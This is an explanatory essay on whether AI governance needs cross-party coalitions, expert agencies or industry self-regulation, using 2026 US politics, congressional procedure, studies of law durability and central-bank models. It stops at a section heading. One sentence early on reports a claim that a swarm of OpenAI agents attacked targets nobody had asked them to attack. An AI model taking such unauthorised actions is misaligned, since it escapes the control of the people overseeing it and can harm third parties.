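# Political institutions, party conflict and expert management in governing transformative technologies

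## What the dispute is about, and how laws are made

A transformative technology is one that affects the economy, security or society enough to change how a country lives or governs itself. Atomic energy is the usual historical example, and many researchers, executives and legislators now count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as another. People who want such technologies governed well disagree about who should govern them. Some favor political institutions, the lasting bodies and procedures that make binding collective decisions, such as legislatures, elections, parties and courts. Others put more trust in experts, in private talks between officials and companies, or in rules that companies write for themselves.

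The disagreement came to a head in Washington in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked his own industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July a swarm of AI agents belonging to the rival company OpenAI had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside every frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models), and he promised that Anthropic would admit them whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the United States to seek terms with authoritarian governments. He noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

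Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Their employees had taken this position earlier. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 people at frontier developers wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support work on ways to slow down together.

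President Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. He conceded that some regulation was necessary, according to AP's *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), but gave no specifics. The next day he wrote that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He argued that a slowdown would hand the lead to China and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs his council of science advisers, told the executives to slow down if they were frightened and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes both men.

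Both chambers of Congress had planned only a brief session before campaigning until mid-November, according to *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026). A group of House Democrats asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep members in town until they had passed safeguards, but he sent them home on 16 September for seven weeks. He said Congress could not draft a law yet because "nobody in the room knows yet what that should look like", and that company executives should "self-police" in the meantime (Shutt, *House leaves for break without action on AI, affordability*). Democrats won both chambers in November. In early December there was still no comprehensive federal law on AI, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

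The heads of the companies said that they could not manage the problem alone, while the president's adviser and the Speaker told them that they could. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a poor position from which to set the pace for everybody. The question is whether governing a technology of this kind requires legislatures, parties and coalitions of people who otherwise oppose one another, or whether experts, quiet negotiation or private rules can do enough.

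### Three versions of the dependence claim

"AI governance depends on politics" can mean at least three things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others untouched.

The strong version of the claim is that governance cannot be effective without a broad cross-party coalition, in which members of opposing parties support the same measure, often for different reasons. On a fair reading, governance is effective if developers comply and behave differently than they otherwise would have. A single clear counterexample would then refute the claim, such as a law that one party passed over the other's objections and that companies obeyed. China is an immediate difficulty because it has no opposing parties from which to build a coalition. Either Chinese rules on technology are ineffective, or the strong version applies only to competitive democracies. Its defenders could also rescue it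 by counting only lasting governance as effective, but that would make it a claim about durability.

The middle version holds that binding rules need political institutions, though one party may suffice. To refute it, a critic would have to find a rule that an unwilling company obeyed with no legislature, agency or court behind it. Private companies might enforce such a rule. An insurer could refuse to cover an unaudited model, for example, or a supplier could refuse to sell chips to a company that breaks an industry code. These cases are hard to judge because insurance policies and supply contracts depend partly on courts to enforce them. If "binding" just means "enforceable by the state", the middle version is true by definition and no evidence could count against it. A better test is whether companies keep to a rule when doing so costs them money and they would rather stop.

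According to the weak version, experts or companies can make workable rules without political support, and winning politicians over only makes those rules more durable. Durability is how long a law or institution keeps working as intended after its creators lose power. In one case that fits this version, Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on returning to office in 2025 and did not issue a fuller one of his own until more than 16 months later, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). But single cases settle little, since Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order against job discrimination by federal contractors lasted until January 2025 without a vote of Congress behind it.

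Refuting the weak version would therefore require comparing many rules and finding that those with broad support lasted no longer than the rest. Finding that they did last longer would still be ambiguous, since uncontroversial rules attract broad support and also give later governments little reason to repeal them. The word "only" would also be wrong if rules made without political support turn out never to bind anyone, because the weak version would then claim too little.

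### Terms, and a distinction

Technocracy is rule, or the management of a policy area, by people who hold their posts for their expertise rather than by election. The Federal Reserve's control of American interest rates is an example. A technocratic body usually gets its powers through delegation, in which a legislature grants an agency or other body the power to make decisions within stated limits. Congress, for example, requires medicines to be safe and effective and leaves the Food and Drug Administration to judge each drug. McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, uses this arrangement to answer the complaint that legislators do not understand the technology. Nobody expects a senator to know pharmacology before voting on drug law. Legislators choose the goals and need to know which experts to trust. If that is right, Speaker Johnson's reason for waiting is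 weaker than it sounds, although Congress would still have to choose the goals and decide what kind of regulator should pursue them.

Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue and how far it affects votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll from November 2026 in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters may feel differently about the two. Polarisation is the movement of parties, or of their voters, towards opposite positions, as happened with American climate policy after the early 1990s. An issue can be salient without being polarised. In September 2026 both parties were divided internally over AI. The Republican congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session that her own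 Speaker opposed, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligent AI while other Democrats favoured safety reviews or incident reports.

A veto point is a stage at which one actor can stop a measure, as when a committee chair never schedules a hearing on a bill. Political disengagement is a decision or habit of staying out of elections, lobbying, parties and public argument. An engineer who worries about AI but never votes or writes to a representative is politically disengaged.

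People who say that AI should be "kept out of politics" tend to confuse politics with partisanship. Politics here means settling disagreements among people who must all live with the result, and partisanship means loyalty to a side. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* quotes a statement by the House Democrats who asked for a delayed recess. They granted that "reasonable minds may disagree" about how to regulate, which invited political debate in this sense. The House's early departure owed more to partisanship. Republican leaders wanted vulnerable members at home campaigning, and leaving a day early also avoided a vote on impeaching the defence secretary, which Thomas Massie, a fellow Republican, could have forced.

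Partisanship and politics overlap in practice, because legislators also use parties to organise a majority. People can want less partisanship around AI, and perhaps get it, but the politics would be harder to remove. If the company heads "self-police", the disagreement about how fast to go remains, and they settle it for everyone else.

### How Congress makes a law

After a member introduces a bill in the House of Representatives or the Senate, the chamber's officers send it to the committee that covers its subject. The committee can hold hearings, amend the bill and vote to send it on, or do nothing, which is how most bills fail. AI bills can involve unusually many committees because AI affects security, jobs, energy and consumer protection at once. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a 269-page draft from June 2026 that would have gone to as many as eight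 House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. By mid-September, none had reached a vote of the full House. A single committee for AI would remove some of the obstacles, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea in November to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Those leaders belonged to the party that had just won, so this was not one party blocking the other.

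A bill that leaves committee needs floor time, which the Speaker largely controls in the House, and then a simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 House members vote. The Senate also passes bills by simple majority, but opponents can prolong debate indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators. Some tax and spending measures can avoid the filibuster through a special budget procedure, but safety rules for AI models would mostly not qualify. Both chambers must approve the same text.

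The bill goes next to the president, who can sign it into law or veto it. Congress can override a veto if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber agree. Bills that have not completed this process expire when a Congress ends, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

In the November elections, Democrats won 56 Senate seats and had reached 260 House seats by early December, with two races undecided, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*. From January, they can lose the votes of 42 of their own House members and still pass a bill in that chamber.

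| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 of 435 | none |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 of 100 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 11 |

A Senate majority could vote to abolish the filibuster for ordinary bills, as earlier majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. That would remove the need for four Republican senators, but the president could still veto bills. For federal law in 2027 and 2028, the strong and middle versions of the dependence claim therefore mean nearly the same thing in practice, which is that one party cannot legislate alone. This follows from American procedure and the result of one election, not from a general truth about technology. With 60 senators and a president of their own party, Democrats would not need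 Republican support.

State legislatures can pass their own laws, and Democrats took full control of six more states in the same elections. A large part of the dispute is therefore about what Congress can do to state laws. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. "Floor preemption" displaces only state laws weaker than the federal standard and lets stricter ones stand.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

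An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Its force comes from the Constitution or from a statute passed by Congress. Within those limits, a president can tell agencies what to investigate, set conditions on government purchases, create a task force, or use emergency powers that Congress granted long ago. Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump's remark about the powers he already holds is true to that extent.

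A president cannot use an executive order to repeal a statute, levy a tax, spend money that Congress has not provided, or create a crime. In the leading case, from 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. The next president can also cancel an executive order by signing a new one.

The dispute is over state AI laws. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge these laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that an executive order "can't block states", according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has argued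 the same through a year of federal moves, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Both men had an interest in saying so, but they seem right on the narrow legal point, because the order provides for lawsuits and the withholding of funds, and state laws stay in force until a judge or Congress displaces them.

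Agencies can also fail to carry out instructions. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the offending state laws, and National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* still listed that review as stalled in May 2026. Pressure may achieve some of what the order cannot do directly. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, after xAI and the Justice Department sued and before any court ruled. It is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed, because Colorado's legislators had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before the order.

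### Five positions

Those who favour broad coalitions argue that binding rules need support from opposing parties, both to pass a legislature and to survive the next change of government. Advocates of expert agencies want elected politicians to set the goals and delegate the decisions to specialists, who can revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a law. Supporters of quiet negotiation think that officials, companies and rival governments concede more in private. Campaigners answer that legislators act only when voters care, and that open conflict between parties, though unpleasant, can make voters care. Defenders of private rules reject even the middle version of the dependence claim. They want developers to write the standards and independent auditors to check them, arguing that developers know their systems best and do not have to wait for a vote.

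## The case that binding rules need broad political coalitions

The argument for seeking agreement between opposing parties on AI rules has four premises. Some developers will not follow a costly rule voluntarily, so somebody must be able to compel them. Expertise cannot settle the choices these rules involve about values, who gains and who bears the risk. A rule lasts only if a coalition defends it after enactment. And a rich, concentrated industry will bend rules in its favour unless an organised group pushes back. Even if all four premises are true, it does not follow that the coalition has to be broad.

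### Some developers will not comply voluntarily

A developer that holds a model back for six months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, while much of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. If its rivals don't wait, it also loses business to them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were describing this problem. It can arise even if no company is reckless, because every company might prefer that all of them test for six months and each might still release early.

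In 1973 the economist Thomas Schelling described the same trap among ice hockey players. Many thought helmets were sensible, but most played without one because it was a slight handicap and nobody wanted to be the only one wearing it. Some said they would gladly wear a helmet if the league made everybody do so. The National Hockey League eventually required helmets for players who joined from 1979 onwards.

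The hockey example supports the premise but also exposes a gap in the argument, because a private league solved the problem without a legislature. The league could do this because a player who refused had nowhere else to play at that level. No private body has that kind of power over frontier developers today. A company that left an industry agreement on testing could keep selling its models, and a foreign developer might never have joined. Unless chip suppliers or insurers gain such power, the state is the only plausible enforcer.

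How much one noncompliant company matters depends on the risk. Nine compliant companies out of ten may be enough if harm depends on how careful developers are on average, but not if a single careless company can cause a catastrophe. In both cases, the need for compulsion supports only the middle version of the dependence claim, that binding rules need political institutions. It doesn't show that they need a broad coalition, because a fine costs a company the same whether 51 senators voted for the statute or 90.

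### Expertise cannot settle who should bear the risk

Suppose every expert agreed that releasing a certain model would bring new medicines two years sooner and add a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. They would still not know whether to release it, because people who accept the same estimates can reasonably want different things. A patient with an untreatable illness might favor release, while a healthy parent of young children might oppose it.

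In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron uses the term "circumstances of politics" for situations in which people need a common course of action but disagree about what it should be. The pace of AI development is such a case. People disagree about it, and they need a common policy because a dangerous model threatens even those who would never have chosen to build it. Waldron thinks that informed people of good faith will go on disagreeing, even about justice and rights, and that they can't settle a dispute by appealing to the correct answer when that is what they disagree about. He defends majority voting in a large legislature because it gives each person's view equal weight, which gives the losers a reason to respect the result.

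The political theorist Bernard Crick made a related case in *In Defence of Politics* (1962). He described politics as a way of reconciling different interests by giving each a share of power in proportion to its importance to the community. He devoted a chapter to defending politics against technology, by which he meant the belief that social problems are engineering problems, which makes political bargaining look like a waste of time.

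*Why the Struggle for Safe AI Must Be Political*, an essay from the Dutch AI safety group AISIG, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that defining a "safe" system is a political choice, because someone has to decide, for example, how much privacy to give up for efficiency. It also draws on the democratic theorist Robert Dahl's principle that everyone affected by a decision should have an equal opportunity to take part in making it.

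None of these writers' arguments requires a cross-party coalition. By Waldron's reasoning, a vote of 51 to 49 would be enough, and that reasoning conflicts with the Senate's 60-vote hurdle, which gives opponents' votes more weight than supporters'. Crick comes closer, because he wants rival interests to be part of the bargain. Dahl's principle, as AISIG uses it, requires more than any national coalition could provide, because AI affects people in nearly every country and even a unanimous Congress would leave most of them out. The essay's proposals include citizens' assemblies with randomly chosen members, which don't need parties.

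This premise also doesn't establish the conclusion, because Waldron and Crick are writing about who ought to decide, while the dependence claim is about what works. An expert board could make a choice about values that it had no right to make, and companies might obey it anyway. The conclusion would follow only if people resist rules they consider illegitimate, or if later governments repeal such rules. That may well be true, but it needs evidence from the history of actual laws. Without that evidence, the premise supports the middle version only as a claim about legitimacy, and a legislature might satisfy even that claim by choosing the goals and delegating the rest.

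### Laws need defenders after they pass

In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020), Patashnik and Weaver complain that policy analysts usually ask whether a measure can pass but rarely whether it will build support afterwards. They want analysts to look for feedback, meaning whether a policy creates people who will fight to keep it (self-reinforcing) or to end it (self-undermining).

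Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, is a standard example of a self-reinforcing policy. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) describe how Lyndon Johnson invited the leaders of the American Medical Association to what they thought was a press conference about Vietnam. When a reporter asked whether doctors would boycott Medicare, Johnson said that of course they would support the law of the land and told the most senior doctor present to confirm it, which the doctor did. Johnson could take this risk because he expected older people to defend their new benefit, and they have done so ever since.

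The best-known comparison of a law that lasted with one that did not comes from Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008). In 1986 Congress cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28% and paid for the cut by closing tax breaks. An early version passed the Senate 97 to 3. The Tax Foundation attributes this to pressure on both parties. Republicans felt they had to support Ronald Reagan, their own president, and Democrats did not want him to outflank them on fairness. Neither pressure lasted. Congress raised the top rate in 1990 and again in 1993, and tax breaks crept back. Keeping the same party in the White House did not protect the reform. Patashnik and Zelizer note that George H. W. Bush, Reagan's former vice president, pushed for new corporate loopholes himself. The damage was limited, and Mehrotra and Bayer, who write of the reform's "unraveling", do not claim that later Congresses completely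 overturned it.

The 1986 tax reform was vulnerable because it left the incentives to lobby in place. A tax break worth $100 million to one industry costs each of 100 million taxpayers a dollar, so the industry will hire a lobbyist to get it back and no taxpayer will hire one to stop it. Thorndike wrote in *Tax Notes* that the act changed tax policy but not tax politics. He thinks the tax cuts of 1981 mattered more, partly because they indexed tax brackets to inflation. Politicians then had to vote for the extra revenue that rising prices had previously brought in automatically by pushing people into higher brackets.

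Airline deregulation went differently. Until 1978, a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. A law passed that year phased out those powers, and the board closed at the end of 1984. New airlines entered, and the old ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Within a few years, an airline that wanted protection from competitors had no board to ask, and many had invested heavily in the new system. Patashnik concludes that reforms last when they destroy the existing network of interests and officials around a policy and change the politics that follows.

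The Senate had passed its airline bill by 83 votes to 9. Both reforms therefore began with broad support from both parties, so the breadth of support cannot explain why one outlasted the other. Broad support did not keep a 1988 Medicare law in place either. Large majorities in both parties voted to extend Medicare to the costs of catastrophic illness and to charge better-off older people for it. Those people protested, and Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it. The IBM Center for The Business of Government includes this case in its account of the book.

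Airline deregulation may also have lasted because it worked. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, review later calls for renewed regulation and find little reason to second-guess the reform. The case is also an imperfect guide to AI because deregulation needed no inspectors once the board had closed, whereas an AI safety law would need staff, money and enforcement every year. A hostile government could weaken the law by withholding these, without repealing anything.

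Changes to federal purchasing in the 1990s are perhaps a closer parallel, because officials had to keep carrying them out. Kelman (2008), who led that effort in the Clinton administration, reports Patashnik's mixed verdict in *How to sustain reforms*. The changes won over career staff and created new supporters among technology suppliers, but the old interest groups survived, and members of Congress still gained more from exposing scandals than from letting officials take risks.

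### What happens to laws that diverse coalitions write

Case studies can mislead because an author chooses them knowing how they ended. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, used statistics to study which significant federal laws later Congresses amended. They estimated how the probability of amendment varied with political conditions at enactment, chiefly whether one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically. They also considered later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself.

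Maltzman and Shipan's main result, that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones, complicates the case for broad coalitions. They explain that a unified coalition can entrench what it wants and protect it from later change. A diverse coalition may also have to settle for vague or contradictory clauses, which each side hopes to fix when it next has the votes.

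In a later project, described in the grants database Grantome, the same two researchers again found that laws last longer when one party controls the government and the two chambers are ideologically similar. But they also found that laws last longer if they are less complex and were less divisive at the outset. The companion report on Grantome confirms that Congress amends laws sooner if they passed under divided government. The researchers list bipartisan agreement among the conditions they examined, but not among those they found to matter.

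These findings are compatible, because one party can hold power and still pass a law that many of its opponents support. Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency in 1965, for example, and about half of House Republicans voted for the final Medicare bill. A law that passes narrowly under divided government after a bitter fight has neither advantage. For a coalition on AI in 2027, with a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, the finding on divided government is discouraging, but the finding on divisiveness gives some reason to seek Republican votes anyway.

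The studies do not fully measure whether a law keeps working. Maltzman and Shipan counted changes to the original bargain, but an amendment may strengthen a law as well as weaken it. A law on frontier models that went unamended for ten years would probably have stopped working long before then. It is also hard to separate the effect of divided government from the effect of the kind of bill that passes under it.

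So the premise holds in a modified form. Laws seem to need defenders after enactment, but those defenders need not have voted for them or belong to different parties. This supports the weak version of the dependence claim, that winning political support makes rules last. Durability also matters for compliance because, according to the report on Grantome, companies that expect a law to change soon have little reason to spend money on obeying it. A rule that companies expect to change may therefore fail while it is still in force.

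It is not obvious who would defend an AI safety law, because the people it saved from an accident would never find out. Its more likely defenders are those who have spent money because of it, such as auditors who built a business testing models, or developers who paid to comply and want their rivals to pay too.

### Industry power needs a counterweight

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology does not by itself raise most people's living standards. During the early industrial revolution in Britain, factory owners took most of the gains, while wages barely rose for decades and working days grew longer. The gains spread later in the nineteenth century, as workers won the vote and the legal right to form unions. Economic historians still disagree about how long wages stagnated and whether these political changes or other causes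 explain why they then rose. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, the distribution of gains from AI will depend heavily on whether anyone outside the industry has the power to bargain over it.

Technically sound advice can unintentionally damage such a counterweight. *Economics versus Politics* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2013) gives the example of trade unions. A union that raises its members' wages distorts the labour market, and many economists would advise a government to limit its power to do so. But higher wages are a main reason workers join, so limiting that power reduces membership. Unions have also founded political parties and campaigned for democracy, so weakening them may leave employers politically unopposed and make the eventual result worse, even if the economic gain is real.

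Acemoglu and Robinson express this in a model with two periods. In the first, the government has some freedom to follow expert advice. In the second, political power decides. Let x₁ and x₂ be the policies in the two periods, ordered so that a higher number is better for groups that are already powerful, and let W₁ and W₂ be society's welfare in each. If the periods were unconnected, the best x₁ would be the one at which W₁ peaks, where its slope W₁′ is zero. But today's policy affects tomorrow's distribution of power, p₂ = π(x₁), and that power determines tomorrow's policy, x₂ = ξ(p₂). The best first choice then has to satisfy

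W₁′(x₁) + W₂′(x₂) · ξ′(p₂) · π′(x₁) = 0

The product after the plus sign is the political side effect. Helping powerful groups now gives them more power later, so π′ is positive. They use that power to get more favourable policy, so ξ′ is positive too. If later policy already favours them more than is good for society, favouring them further lowers welfare, so W₂′ is negative. The product is then negative, and the government should favour these groups less than today's economics alone would suggest. If policy does not shift power, or power does not shift policy, the ordinary economic advice stands.

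Acemoglu and Robinson give American finance as one example. After the Depression, the United States had banking rules that made little economic sense, such as a ban on banks operating across state lines. Removing some of them brought faster growth, so the advice to do so was sound. But between 1980 and 2005 the financial sector's profits grew by 800% in real terms, compared with 250% for other businesses, and its political donations rose from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006. The sector used its influence to win further deregulation in 1994 and 1999 and, perhaps more importantly, to keep regulators away from new products such as credit default swaps. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this encouraged the risk-taking behind the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In the model, the early reforms raised both W₁ and p₂, and the banks used the extra power to push x₂ further from what was good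 for everyone else.

They describe their examples as mainly illustrative, which is fair. Nobody can test whether the banks would have grown as powerful without the early reforms of the 1980s, and new trading technology would have enlarged the sector anyway.

The example is also evidence against relying on broad coalitions. The 1999 law passed the Senate by 90 votes to 8 and the House by 362 to 57, with both parties siding with the banks. A counterweight to an industry has to be independent of it, and a cross-party majority may not be. The unions that Acemoglu and Robinson have in mind often worked through a single party, as in Britain and Scandinavia. The premise therefore supports the middle version, with an organised opposition added, but gives almost no support to the strong version.

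Licensing only a few vetted companies to work on frontier AI might be the safest arrangement technically, but it could make those companies harder to govern. Acemoglu and Robinson compare two mining booms in which open access was economically wasteful. From 1851 the Australian colony of Victoria let anyone who paid for a licence dig for gold. The diggers organised against the fee and some took up arms. After 35 people had died in the fighting, the diggers won cheaper licences that carried the right to vote. Eight of them entered the colony's legislature and in 1856 helped pass the first effective secret ballot. Sierra Leone gave one company almost exclusive rights to its diamonds in 1935, and its first political parties formed among chiefs and other elites. The two colonies differed in many other ways, so the comparison only suggests that licensing a few firms has political drawbacks.

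### Objections and replies

Coalitions dilute policy because every additional group can demand a concession. Patashnik and Zelizer observe that the losers in a fight over a law often get to write some of their own preferences into it. Sometimes the groups cannot agree and no law passes. *Divided government and the legislative productivity of congress, 1945-94*, which covers all 17,663 public laws of that period, finds that Congress produced less landmark legislation under divided government. Political scientist Benjamin Schneer extended the question back to the first Congress and also found an effect, but in the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns* he described it as "on the margin".

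The usual reply is that a weak law that lasts can do more good than a strong one that does not. A strict rule that would halve a risk but has a 20% chance of surviving reduces the risk by 10% in expectation, while a mild rule that would cut it by 20% and has an 80% chance of surviving reduces it by 16%. Ghana's prime minister, Kofi Busia, took the strict course in December 1971, when he agreed with the International Monetary Fund to devalue the currency by 44%. The devaluation made economic sense, according to Acemoglu and Robinson, but the old exchange rate had favoured the urban groups whose support he depended on. The army overthrew him two weeks later and reversed the devaluation. The reply holds only if concessions make laws last longer, and Maltzman and Shipan's results give reason to doubt that they reliably do.

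A single party has also passed a lasting law on its own. No Republican in either chamber voted for the final version of the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law of 2010, but insurers obeyed its ban on turning away people who were already ill. When Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2017, their attempt to repeal the law failed because three of their own senators voted with the Democrats. Defenders of coalitions can answer that the law had by then gained supporters among patients, hospitals and insurers in both parties' states. This is a good defense of the weak version of their claim, but not of the strong version, that such a law could not have been effective in the first place. They could add that health insurance is not a transformative technology, but they would then have to explain why technology makes agreement between parties more necessary.

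The last objection is that a broad coalition may be necessary for binding rules but doesn't guarantee good ones. A large coalition can pass a law that requires the wrong tests, or one that no agency has the staff to enforce. This leaves the argument intact, since its four premises concern only what binding rules need, but it does affect where effort should go. More work on coalitions makes sense if the main obstacle to an AI law is a missing majority, but winning over more Republican senators will not help if nobody yet knows how to test a model for the danger that the law names.

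## The case for handing decisions to expert agencies

Someone has to test an AI model to find out whether it would help a novice make a nerve agent, and test it again after the next update. Congress cannot settle the question by voting. People who favour expert agencies generalise from cases like this, and want politicians to choose a goal and then leave such decisions to the agency. This position fits the middle version of the dependence claim, because a legislature still has to create the agency. It conflicts with the strong version, because a single party with enough votes could create one.

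### Knowledge, speed and longer horizons

The American government already has a small group of AI testing specialists in the Commerce Department. They have completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers often give them versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that they can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Some of this work takes place in classified settings, with experts from other agencies. A congressional committee could not run these tests itself, though it could hold a hearing on the results.

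Agencies can also act quickly, depending on their powers. On Sunday 15 March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate by a full percentage point. By contrast, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace hazards, took more than seven years on average to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010, according to Congress's auditors. The Fed's committee can change rates with a vote, while OSHA has to publish a proposal, answer comments and prepare for lawsuits. An AI agency that had to write every new test into a regulation would fall years behind the developers.

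The argument about time horizons comes mainly from the economist Garett Jones. In *10% Less Democracy* (2020), he accepts that democracies are far better than dictatorships at avoiding famines and mass killing. He thinks rich countries could keep those benefits while giving voters slightly less control, for example through longer terms and more appointed officials. American senators serve six years, and the economists Paola Conconi, Giovanni Facchini and Maurizio Zanardi found that they vote for more trade protection in the last two. The pattern disappears among senators who are retiring or hold safe seats, which suggests the approaching election causes it. The economist Alexander Whalley found that Californian cities with appointed treasurers paid 13% to 23% less to borrow than cities with elected ones.

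Other evidence is harder to interpret. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found that households pay less for electricity in states where voters elect the utility regulators. Elected regulators may serve consumers better, or they may please voters now by letting companies invest too little in the network. Much of the evidence for appointing officials also comes from narrow jobs in which performance can be measured by a number, such as a city's borrowing cost. An AI regulator might do its best work by preventing accidents, which is harder to measure.

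### Brennan's more radical claim

Jones wants a little less democracy, but the philosopher Jason Brennan questions whether people have a right to it at all. His *Against Democracy* (2016) compares voters to jurors. Brennan argues that it would be unfair to enforce a jury's verdict if the jurors had ignored the evidence or could not follow it. Voters also make decisions that the state imposes by force on people who did not choose them, and surveys show that many voters know very little about politics. Brennan concludes that citizens are entitled to competent decisions. He would prefer "epistocracy", in which political power depends partly on knowledge, if it worked better than democracy.

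He discusses several forms, including voting exams, extra votes for the well informed, and a lottery whose winners must study before they vote. The form closest to an expert agency is a council that can veto laws but not write them. Such a council could strike down a statute that exempted dangerous AI models from testing, but it could not create a testing requirement. Adding a veto point also favours whatever rules are already in force, and the United States currently has very few federal rules on AI.

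The usual objection to epistocracy is that any voter exam would exclude disproportionate numbers of poor people and minorities. Brennan replies that uninformed votes may not serve those groups' interests anyway, and that the injustice lies in what left them uninformed. This reply seems too quick, because politicians may neglect people who cannot vote. For AI in particular, a test of political knowledge would also not select people who understand neural networks, and people who do understand them disagree sharply about the danger. The case for agencies does not depend on Brennan's argument, since a legislature that everybody elected can give an agency its powers.

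### The central-bank argument with numbers

The best-developed argument for insulating experts from politics concerns inflation. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made it in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in 1983. Suppose that a government wants to minimise the loss

L = π² + λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is expected inflation. Workers and firms set wages and prices based on πᵉ, so inflation above that level makes labour cheaper than planned and raises output. Politicians want an output gain of k, and λ is the weight they put on getting it. The first term measures the harm from inflation, and the second measures the harm from missing the output target.

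Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4. If people expect no inflation and the government delivers none, the loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8. But once people have fixed their wages, the government can do better. Taking πᵉ as given, its best choice is

π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ)

If people expect zero inflation (πᵉ = 0), the government's best choice is 1.33, which cuts the loss to 5.33. But people can work this out, so they will not expect zero. If they expect 1.33, the government's best choice rises to 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it rises again. This continues until the government no longer wants to exceed what people expect, at π = λk = 2. Inflation is then no surprise, so output gains nothing. The loss is 2² + 8 = 12, compared with 8 if the government could have committed to zero inflation. Nobody in the model is foolish or corrupt. Everyone would be better off with zero inflation, but people cannot believe the government's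 promise to deliver it.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that the government should appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. A banker with a λ of 0.1 settles at inflation of 0.4. Society still judges the result by its own λ of 0.5, and its loss falls to 0.4² + 8 = 8.16. A banker who cares only about inflation would be best only if the economy suffered no shocks that people could not have foreseen when they set wages. Suppose that a shock raises output by 3 in half of all years and lowers it by 3 in the other half, and that the banker can respond after seeing it.

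| Banker's λ | Average inflation | Society's loss without shocks | Society's average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as society) | 2 | 12 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 8.16 | 11.95 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 12.5 |

The banker with a λ of zero never softens a slump, so society does worse than it does under the banker with a λ of 0.1. The best value in this example is about 0.14.

AI policy could have a similar commitment problem. A government may announce that it will block any model that fails a safety test, but relent when a developer has spent billions on a model that narrowly fails and its shares fall. Developers who expect this will spend less on passing the test. Giving the decision to a regulator known to care less than the government about lost revenue makes the threat believable. However, as in the last column of the table, a regulator who cared nothing about benefits would also block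 a model that hospitals badly needed.

### Does central-bank independence work?

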